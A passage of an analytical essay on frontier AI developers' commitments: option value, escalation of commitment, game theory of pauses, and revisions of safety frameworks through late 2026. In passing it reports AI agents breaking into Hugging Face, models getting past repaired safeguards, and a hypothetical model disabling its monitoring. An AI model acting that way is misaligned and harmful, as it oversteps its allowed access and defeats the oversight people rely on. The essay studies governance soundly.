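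Fisher showed that option value is formally the same in Arrow and Fisher's work as in Dixit and Pindyck's. But in Dixit and Pindyck's investment model, a firm that doesn't build gets zero, while in Arrow and Fisher's environmental model, society still has the valley and whatever it is worth. A firm deciding whether to build therefore leaves out the value other people would keep if it didn't.

Courts can narrow the gap for moderate harms, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack might do so. But courts can't collect 10,000 from a company worth 1,000. Rules that apply before the harm, or compulsory insurance, would work better for the largest losses, though an insurer's assets are limited too.

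The gap may be smaller than this for several reasons. Executives would suffer in a worldwide disaster too, so they have more at stake than their shares. The founders who control Anthropic and the foundation that controls OpenAI can choose to weigh harm to outsiders, and both companies are public benefit corporations. Society also gains more than the firm does from a successful product. If the pilot's benefit to everyone were 300 instead of 30, the world would break even at 3 per cent as well. The companies reason in roughly this way when they weigh future cures and prosperity against the risks. But this requires estimating both the benefits and the risks, and the people who would share the loss have no say in those estimates.

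The comparison with "doing nothing" also assumes that the danger goes away if the company abstains. If a rival would run the same pilot with less care, abstaining gains little. Amodei makes a similar argument when he says that a halt would hand the lead to authoritarian states. The claim may be right, but each company's decision then depends on a guess about the others, and each can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

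### What an option on a training run would need

Adner and Levinthal's conditions suggest that a developer could call a large training run an option only if it first had a stated signal, an exit date and someone with the authority to stop the run.

The signal has to be an observable event that could plausibly happen. A developer might say that it will end the run if a partly trained version of the model disables its monitoring in any test. A condition such as "if we lose confidence in the model's safety" would not work, because a confident team could always continue.

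The date removes the need to prove failure. Engineers can nearly always say that another month of work might fix the problem, and no one can show that they are wrong. If the date is 1 March, the run ends unless the developer has produced the required evidence by then.

The third condition is harder for these companies to meet than for most. The executives Adner and Levinthal had in mind can stop a project calmly because they have others. Alphabet and Meta have large businesses apart from AI models, but OpenAI and Anthropic largely depend on the next model, so even their chief executives are like the manager whose career depends on the project. The power to stop the run would need to belong to someone who doesn't depend on it, such as a committee of independent directors or an outside evaluator. Adner and Levinthal also doubted that a whole firm can bind itself to a narrow response, since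 it may later have good reasons to change course.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts comes closest to this, since it has a signal and a time limit. However, it pauses one activity rather than ending a project, and OpenAI's own staff decide when to resume.

An option on a share expires if its owner does nothing, whereas Anthropic's delayed training goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. Press reports gave a month in which training would start, not a date on which the project would lapse. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in its research works the same way. Both delays may give the company useful time, and it may well act on what it finds, but the burden falls on whoever wants to stop.

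Companies have good reason to dislike strict rules, which will sometimes end a run that would have turned out well. But a strict rule can still be worth having if it prevents a large enough loss. Each good factory that the imaginary company wrongly cancels costs it a gain of 80, so a rule that cancelled a hundred of them would cost 8,000. The company would still be better off with that rule if it prevented a single loss of 10,000.

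Outsiders could judge the companies by what they abandon, as Adner and Levinthal suggest. OpenAI stopped working with the family of models behind the July attack only after the attack, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the point of release, after tests. Better evidence would be how many large training runs each company has ended early because of a safety finding, and how much of the budget it had spent by then. If a company has never ended one, either its models have been safe enough to continue or it would have continued whatever it found, and outsiders can't tell which from a list of completed models.

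## Escalation of commitment and lock-in from investment in computing power

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more resources into a failing project because of what has already been invested in it. People who chose the project find it harder to give up. AI developers have promised enormous sums for computing power, often years ahead, so they might continue after they have good reason to stop. But contracts and debts could also keep unbiased managers from stopping.

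### Staw's investment experiment

Research on escalation began with Staw's (1976) *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, a role-playing exercise in which 240 business students made investment decisions for an imaginary company whose income was falling. Some chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division should get an extra $10 million for development, while the others read that someone else had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

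The students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most, about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a bad result may invest more to justify their first decision.

The finding has proved hard to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's exercise, translated into Polish, to 365 people. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no measurable difference. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their choice in writing, because writing about a decision also helps people remember it. But if people escalate to justify themselves,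 the missing step may have mattered.

Other attempts had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw in a preregistered test.

The evidence that past spending influences people is stronger. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 measurements from research published between 1976 and 2013. In the 62 that involved deciding whether to keep funding a project, having already spent money raised people's willingness to continue by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The typical person who had already spent money was keener to go on than about two-thirds of those who had not. The effect was larger when more time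 had passed between the first decision and the next, which is worrying for projects that take years. Training in economics did not reliably reduce it.

These averages may not apply to chief executives. Most of the studies used students and imaginary money, and Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students experienced in economic decisions. Results also varied a lot. In a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no one has tested the effect of personal responsibility with real consequences.

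### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Most of this research concerns individuals making one or two decisions. Ross and Staw (1993) studied escalation by a whole company in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, which follows the Long Island Lighting Company's attempt to build and run a nuclear power plant at Shoreham.

The company announced the plant in 1966 and estimated its cost at $75 million. Its reasons were economic, since demand for electricity on Long Island was growing and nuclear power looked cheap. Two years later the company enlarged the design from about 540 to 820 megawatts, which meant reworking the plans.

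Opponents then fought the plant in long public hearings, and the company did not get its construction permit until 1973. Regulators changed their requirements and construction went slowly, so costs kept rising and were approaching $2 billion by the late 1970s. The original economic case was weakening, but managers had spent a decade defending the plant in public. They could blame each delay on protesters or regulators, which made the next delay seem avoidable. By then, the company's reputation and its managers' belief in nuclear power were important reasons for continuing.

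After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in a plan. By then the company had nearly finished the plant and had borrowed heavily to pay for it, but it needed regulators' permission to recover the cost from customers. If it abandoned the plant, it risked bankruptcy. In 1984 it stopped paying dividends and appointed a new chief executive, William Catacosinos, who continued the project, now largely so that the company could survive.

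The plant ran only in low-power tests and never supplied electricity commercially. The project cost more than $5 billion, around seventy times the first estimate. In 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar, and the state agreed to let the company raise its rates to recover much of the cost.

Ross and Staw attributed this to several causes rather than one bias. In their account, the project's economic promise mattered most at the beginning, psychological and social pressures grew as it ran into trouble, and the company's structure and outside forces sustained it later. The exit supports this reading, since the company gave up because the state had made that affordable, not because its managers had changed their minds about the past.

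Shoreham is only one case, however, and the researchers knew how it ended. Other American utilities also spent far more than planned on nuclear plants, but finished them and ran them for decades. If Shoreham had opened too, people might now see its managers as determined instead of stubborn.

### Bias, lock-in and good reasons to continue

Escalation, lock-in and sensible persistence can look the same from outside. The bad factory from the pilot-plant example illustrates the differences. The company has already spent 70 on it, and it will be worth 40 when complete.

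- If finishing costs another 30, the company still gains 10 by going on. This is rational persistence.
- If finishing costs another 50, going on loses 10 more. A company that continues because it has already spent 70 is escalating.
- If finishing costs 50 but stopping would bring cancellation charges of 20, going on is again the cheaper choice. The company is locked in.

The 70 matters only to the managers in the second case. The cancellation charge matters because the company pays it only if it stops. Bowen and Radzicki (1991) argued in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* that such charges may be crucial to decisions to continue, and therefore to judging whether those decisions were irrational.

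Managers may also have private reasons to continue a project. GLOBIS Insights summarises a review by Dmitriy Chulkov and Mayur Desai that classes escalation as rational when managers are protecting their reputations or gambling on a risky project because it might pay off hugely. A manager who hides a failure until after the next promotion may be acting rationally, even though the company loses money.

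Staw's experiment suggests testing a commitment by asking what someone with no part in the original decision would do. Andrew Grove did this at Intel in 1985, when the company was losing money on memory chips. He asked his colleague Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that a new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips, and the two decided to do it themselves.

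| Pattern | Why the company continues | What a newcomer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Its managers want to justify earlier choices or avoid admitting a loss | Stop |
| Lock-in | Stopping would cost more than going on | Regret the contracts, but continue until the terms change |
| Rational persistence | The remaining benefits exceed the remaining costs | Continue willingly |

Catacosinos did not start the Shoreham project, but he kept it going for almost five years. This suggests lock-in mattered more than self-justification by the mid-1980s, though a new chief executive can also inherit a company's beliefs.

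### Ghemawat on the value of commitment

The economist Pankaj Ghemawat thought that companies could not avoid commitments of this kind and that good strategy depended on them. In his 1991 book *Commitment*, he argued that strategies persist because a few large choices are hard to reverse. A company may be stuck with specialised factories or unable to buy back a business it has sold. Such choices can cause lasting trouble, but they can also bring lasting success, since advantages that rivals can easily copy or undo seldom last.

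Commitment can also discourage competitors. In an earlier study, Ghemawat described how the chemical company DuPont expanded its capacity to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in the 1970s. DuPont had a cheaper process than its rivals and hoped that building early would persuade them not to build. A factory that DuPont could easily sell would have deterred rivals less, since they might have waited for it to change its mind.

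Ghemawat's case for early commitment is the opposite of Quinn's advice to delay large commitments until the company has learned more. Ghemawat still saw value in flexibility, and wanted managers to weigh it against the advantage of committing early. For AI developers, that advantage is fairly clear. Chips and electricity are scarce, and a company that orders them two years ahead can train and sell models that a slower rival cannot. But if the rival responds by ordering even more, both companies spend more without gaining a lead, and neither can safely slow down alone.

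### What AI developers owe and what they only plan

News reports often add together signed contracts, letters of intent and forecasts. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Both figures include more than OpenAI was bound to pay at the time. They also cover different periods, so the difference between them is not simply a cut in planned spending.

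| Arrangement | Amount | Status when announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI buys cloud services from Microsoft | A further $250 billion | Contract, October 2025 |
| OpenAI buys computing capacity from Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years | Contract, according to press reports, September 2025 |
| OpenAI buys cloud services from Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Contract, November 2025 |
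| Anthropic buys cloud services from Microsoft | $30 billion | Purchase commitment, November 2025 |
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI as it builds data centres | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent, September 2025 |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spend on data centres and other capital | About $200 billion, $175–185 billion and $115–135 billion | Forecasts for 2026, given to investors in late January (Meta) and early February (Amazon and Alphabet) |

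The three OpenAI purchases total $588 billion, about two-fifths of Altman's $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had other agreements too, but much of the $1.4 trillion evidently consisted of plans. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI shows how little a plan can bind a company. Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement, and in February 2026 it bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

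Amazon and Meta can lower their forecasts of planned capital spending when they next report quarterly results, although by then they will have ordered many of the chips and begun many of the buildings. A commitment of the same size constrains OpenAI and Anthropic more, because they have no other large business to pay for it.

Most of these purchase contracts run for years, and the companies signed them before anyone knew what the models of 2026 would do. OpenAI agreed to its largest contracts in the autumn of 2025, about nine months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Quinn allowed for very large commitments once smaller ones had prepared the way. OpenAI's years of selling models had prepared it well commercially, but it had much less experience of controlling agents and was poorly prepared on safety.

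### What a developer could cancel, resell or reuse

How tightly a contract binds OpenAI depends on what it would owe if it cancelled, and outsiders cannot see those terms. Anthropic's terms should be easier to judge, since American law requires a company to disclose its important obligations when it lists its shares. Even a strict contract may be renegotiated. Oracle would struggle to replace a customer of OpenAI's size quickly, so it might accept smaller or later payments rather than let OpenAI fail. The Shoreham nuclear project ended in a similar bargain, in which New York's electricity customers paid much of the cost.

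Computing power is easier to reuse than a nuclear plant. The chips that train a new model can usually also run existing ones for customers, test safeguards or train smaller models. A developer with too many chips can rent them to others if its contracts allow it. Data centres and their electricity connections outlast the chips and can be used for later ones. Developers can also reassign staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

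Resale has limits, though. New chips make old ones less valuable, so a company that waits two years to sell will get much less for its chips. The price also depends on why the company is selling. If one developer has overbought, its rivals will buy the spare capacity, but if a serious accident persuades governments to limit large training runs, every developer will have spare capacity at once.

A purchase of computing power therefore commits a developer to earning money from that capacity, but not to any particular training run. The developer could cancel a dangerous model and use the machines to serve customers with an older one. This lock-in is weaker than at Shoreham, where the plant had only one use. But customers may leave for a rival's better model, and the older one may not earn enough to pay for the machines. A developer that expects this will be reluctant to hold back a new model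 for long.

### Pauses, and the rise in Anthropic's shares

Frontier developers can stop some of their work for some weeks, even when the delay is costly, which contradicts the strongest claims of lock-in. OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In November Anthropic delayed its next model, and according to Scripps News, Amodei described the effects of its precautions as "costly delays".

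The cost of a pause depends on its length. If OpenAI spent $600 billion on computing evenly over the five years to the end of 2030, it would spend about $330 million a day, or about $3.6 billion over the 11 days of its pause. The pause surely cost less than that, because the company could still sell ChatGPT and use some of the machines for other work. A year with all of its computing power idle would cost $120 billion. The pauses show that a developer can afford to stop for 11 days, but they provide little evidence about an idle year, or about the more likely case in which customers gradually leave over a year without a new model.

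Shareholder pressure may also cause lock-in. Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave it a share price that reacts to its announcements. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News reported. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the listing, although the fall of about a third from the peak might have discouraged the company from announcing bad news. The shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan, and were up 15.9 per cent on the day.

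This is only modest evidence against the idea that investors punish any delay for the sake of safety. Nolan describes rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but some buyers may have been reacting to them. AI shares had also been falling sharply, so part of the rise could have been a rebound. Amodei was asking for laws that would slow his competitors as well, and investors who liked that idea, or who thought a six-week delay would prevent an expensive accident, could have bought shares for entirely commercial reasons.

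The listing may even have reduced Anthropic's lock-in. Shareholders cannot demand their money back as lenders can, and the founders can outvote them. The $81 billion the company raised could pay for quite a long delay. But many AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and a low share price means the next sale of shares raises less money. Investors have not yet had the chance to put pressure on Anthropic in these ways, but they probably would, gradually, if it fell behind for several quarters.

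Commercially, the developers' spending does not fit Staw's idea of escalation very well. The students in his experiment were deciding whether to rescue a division that was losing ground, whereas AI companies are buying more of something that customers want. A new chief executive of OpenAI might well sign many of the same contracts, because demand has grown so quickly. Some of these companies may still have bought too much, but an overly optimistic forecast would be enough to explain that.

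The case for escalation is stronger on safety, where there was plenty of bad news in 2026. Altman and Amodei had both publicly committed themselves to building powerful AI in order to make it safe, which puts them in the position of Staw's responsible students. A biased leader would spend more on the same approach after each failure. OpenAI spent more on monitoring and stronger sandboxes and then resumed training, but a leader who thought the new safeguards had solved the problem would have done the same. The newcomer test would require someone with no stake in the strategy to review the same evidence, with the authority to recommend stopping. So far the companies have invited outsiders mainly to examine the safeguards.

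### Whether small steps slow escalation or hide it

Heracleous and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Henry Moon and others, which found that companies whose managers held differing views invested more gradually and were slower to escalate their commitment to particular projects. Small steps give sceptics repeated chances to object, and managers who must satisfy several factions cannot easily put large sums into one favoured project.

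This may have more to do with disagreement than with small steps. If the managers all think alike, splitting the spending into ten decisions is unlikely to change the outcome. The founders of a frontier developer may disagree about many things, but they started or joined the company because they agreed that it should build powerful AI, and people who stopped believing that have often left.

Small steps can also conceal how much a company has spent. Suppose a plant will be worth 100 when finished, and engineers estimate that finishing it will cost another 60. The company spends 20 a year, but each year the engineers find new problems and again estimate 60. Each year the managers compare 60 with 100 and continue. After ten years they have spent 200 on a plant worth 100 and are no nearer to finishing it. Each decision was reasonable on the figures in front of them, but they ignored that every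 earlier estimate had been too low. Shoreham followed a somewhat similar pattern.

The error would be easier to see if the company kept its old forecasts beside the new ones and set a limit on total spending at the start. An AI developer could do the same for safety by recording, each time it resumes training, which failures it expects its new safeguards to prevent, then checking the list after the next incident. OpenAI's models got past both its repairs of July 2026 and the stronger defences it built in August. Each repair may have been reasonable, and the safeguards may have improved, but these failures should make managers trust the next assurance a little less.

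Experiments have found that people escalate less when they set a minimum target in advance and change course if the project misses it, and when managers are judged on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Both remedies make it less painful to admit a failure. People who face the same decision repeatedly also tend to withdraw eventually, particularly if they can put the money elsewhere, which is somewhat reassuring if the early rounds do no serious harm.

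Remedies for escalation can have side effects. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied a bank's commercial loans and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. But some lenders avoided downgrading risky borrowers because a downgrade would bring intervention from above, and they escalated their commitment instead. AI developers have a similar arrangement, in which rating a model as highly dangerous triggers expensive safeguards. OpenAI's staff nonetheless gave Astra the "Critical" rating.

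## Safety frameworks that can be revised, and the problem of credible commitment

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra caused delay and expense because the company had written down beforehand what it would do at that level. OpenAI could also have revised its published safety framework, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can revise theirs. Quinn would probably have approved of this freedom, since he wanted executives to change their plans as they learned. But outsiders also read a safety framework as a promise, and they have less reason to rely on it if the company can rewrite it.

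### Promises that are best to make and not to keep

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes gain by giving up their freedom to choose. In one of his examples, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve wants to release his hostage but fears that the hostage will go to the police. The hostage would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper can't believe the promise, because a free hostage has every reason to talk. Schelling suggested that the hostage confess to something disgraceful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the hostage talked. The confession would make the promise a credible commitment, meaning one that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

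Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) identifies the same difficulty in government policy. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere and no defences are needed. But if they build on the plain anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can predict this, so they build there. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best when it was announced is no longer the best one to follow later, even though the government has learned nothing new and still has the same goals.

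A developer's promise to pause at some future level of danger is open to the same problem. The company gives up little by making the promise, which immediately helps it recruit staff and win legislators' trust. By the time a model reaches that level, the company already has those benefits, and only the disadvantages of pausing remain.

This complicates the comparison with Quinn, whose executives revised their goals because they had learned something. Time inconsistency gives a company a reason to revise even when it has learned nothing. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds of revision apart, because a company can nearly always point to something it has learned.

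### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause for safety work or proceed, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below combine lost business with each company's own share of the danger. The first number in each pair is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| A proceeds | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

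If B pauses, A loses 1 by pausing and nothing by proceeding. If B proceeds, A loses 5 by pausing and 4 by proceeding. Proceeding is better by 1 either way, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, and both proceed and lose 4 each, when they would have lost only 1 each if both had paused.

A penalty can reverse this. If a regulator imposes a fine of *p* on any developer that proceeds, proceeding alone gives −*p* and proceeding together gives −4 − *p*. Once *p* is above 1, pausing is better whatever the other company does, so both pause and neither pays the fine. The fine must apply to both companies, because if only A faces it, A pauses, B proceeds, and A loses 5.

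An enforceable conditional promise also leads both companies to pause, and only one of them has to be bound by it. Suppose A must pause if B pauses and will proceed if B proceeds, and A can see which B has done. B then loses 1 if it pauses and 4 if it proceeds, so it pauses, and A must pause too.

In practice B may doubt the promise, and A may not see what B is doing. Let *k* be the probability that A would keep its promise to pause, and *d* the probability that A would notice if B secretly proceeded. Pausing gives B an average of 4*k* − 5. Proceeding gives it 4*k*(1 − *d*) − 4, because B avoids a loss only if A keeps its promise and misses the breach. Pausing is better when *k* × *d* is more than a quarter. If B thinks A is 60 per cent likely to keep its word and 40 per cent likely to notice cheating, the product is 0.24, and B proceeds. An honest company that can't inspect its rivals may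 therefore find it about as hard to persuade them to pause as an untrustworthy one that can.

Rivals that expect to face the same choice repeatedly can keep an agreement to pause without an outside enforcer. If both would respond to any breach by proceeding in every later round, pausing is in each one's interest as long as each round matters at least a quarter as much to them as the one before. Two supermarkets would easily meet that condition, but companies that think the next round or two will decide who wins might not.

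### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the lower levels in detail and deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined. It hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, that rivals would copy it, and that governments would act as models reached each threshold.

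The company fell slightly short of its policy in the first year. On its policy update page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It judged the risk minimal. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is sensible, but a series of sensible changes can still weaken a safety standard, as happened when NASA's managers repeatedly accepted more damage to the O-rings.

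Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, excluded theft by insiders from the security standard for level 3, and Anthropic first applied that level's safeguards later that month.

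Other changes tightened the policy. Anthropic added thresholds for models that could speed up AI research and for models that could help state weapons programmes. Every revision kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

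Even then, the promise had exceptions that depended on what others did. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. From version 2.0 of the policy, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to act.

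### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception the general approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. The table compares the earlier versions with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

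| Clause | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What obliges Anthropic to delay | It lacks the safeguards that a model requires | It has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or every close competitor can show this and Anthropic has fallen behind them |
| When the delay can end | The safeguards are in place | The safeguards are adequate or, in the first case, Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
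| Safeguards for future models | Specific requirements at each level, though largely undefined above level 3 | A strong argument for safety, with no fixed list of controls |
| A careless competitor is close | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, with conditions | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

An appendix on competitors contains the two duties to delay. In a third clause, Anthropic commits to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything.

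The appendix leaves out the case where a competitor is close behind and its safety work is weak or unknown. This is the column of the game in which B proceeds, and it may be the usual case, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and since version 3.1 it has stated explicitly that it is free to do so.

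The clause about careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, a demanding condition. If five competitors each independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be about one in three. Anthropic also accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. In the game's terms, its promise has a low *d*.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial ended after more powerful models had appeared. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the higher levels might require protection that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found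 that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The two-developer game doesn't support this by itself. When A pauses alone, A loses 5 and the other developer loses nothing, whereas their combined loss is 8 if both proceed. Anthropic's argument also requires that losing a careful company from the front of the field does more harm than slowing the race does good. That may be true, but Anthropic benefits from believing it. Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". Changing the promise early was more honest than dropping it under pressure, but it meant that nobody saw whether Anthropic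 would have kept it.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Much of the new policy depends on the phrase "highly capable," which means that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A company can cross this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

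Soon afterwards the figures came close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

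On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. On 2 November Anthropic had also added a sentence to its prospectus admitting that in the past it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

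Meeting the threshold does not itself require a pause. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work, search them with AI for threats, attempt ambitious security projects and submit certain risk reports to outside review. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI development would have required security against state-level thieves. Anthropic's delay in November was partly for that kind of work. The company therefore did some of what the older policy would have required, but it chose how long the delay lasted.

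### Broken promise or permitted revision

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had earlier promoted if-then promises for the whole industry, defended the rewrite. He argued that rigid promises had distorted the company's planning and that it had always been free to revise them. The three-month testing deadline is a good example. Looser targets have sometimes worked. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

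Critics think this defence overlooks what people had relied on. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among Anthropic's failings, saying it abandoned the promise to slow or stop unilaterally when the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei answered Calvin at length with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters and its delay of Mythos.

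Karnofsky is right about the procedure. Anthropic published the change, explained it and used a power to amend that it had always reserved, so "broken promise" is not quite accurate. But the critics are right that a duty the board can remove before it applies is in effect a statement of intent, and people outside the company reasonably took "commitment" to mean more than that. Both sides could have seen the problem in 2023, since the first version included the power to amend.

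Anthropic's conduct since then complicates the criticism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Most of this delay came after the policy had stopped requiring such restraint. Such case-by-case caution may protect the public, but it does little to assure a rival deciding whether to pause that Anthropic would pause too.

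### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles Anthropic's older policy. By default, OpenAI is to have the required safeguards whatever its rivals do. It may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly disclose the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

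This clause only lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's appendix describes when Anthropic must be more careful. On paper, OpenAI's promise is now stronger, because it holds unless OpenAI can prove that a rival has misbehaved, while Anthropic's applies only if Anthropic can prove that it leads or that its rivals are careful. Without enough information to prove these things, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, but Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI can still amend the whole document, and it judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

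Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. In the February 2025 version, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many organisations would have to do so, or how similar their safeguards would have to be. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews to some large deployments inside the company, which addresses the danger that release policies miss, but Google still conducts these reviews itself.

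If each company could loosen its safeguards because others had, they could all do so without breaking their own rules. OpenAI tries to prevent this by requiring itself to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. But a rival with the same rule could measure the two companies' safeguards differently, and each could then conclude that it was the more careful one.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

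Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November. Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its models' weights and improve their alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run it. WPXI reported that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

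*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 14-day waiting period applies to every new model that advances the frontier. The period covers only work on making later models more capable, so safety, security and alignment research can continue. Amodei may lengthen it. Anthropic's pause on general releases will last until its filters against misuse improve. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

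Amodei then asked Congress for a law built on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.
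- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei's comparison of this wait to "a control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reactor.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

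Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would stay liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay.

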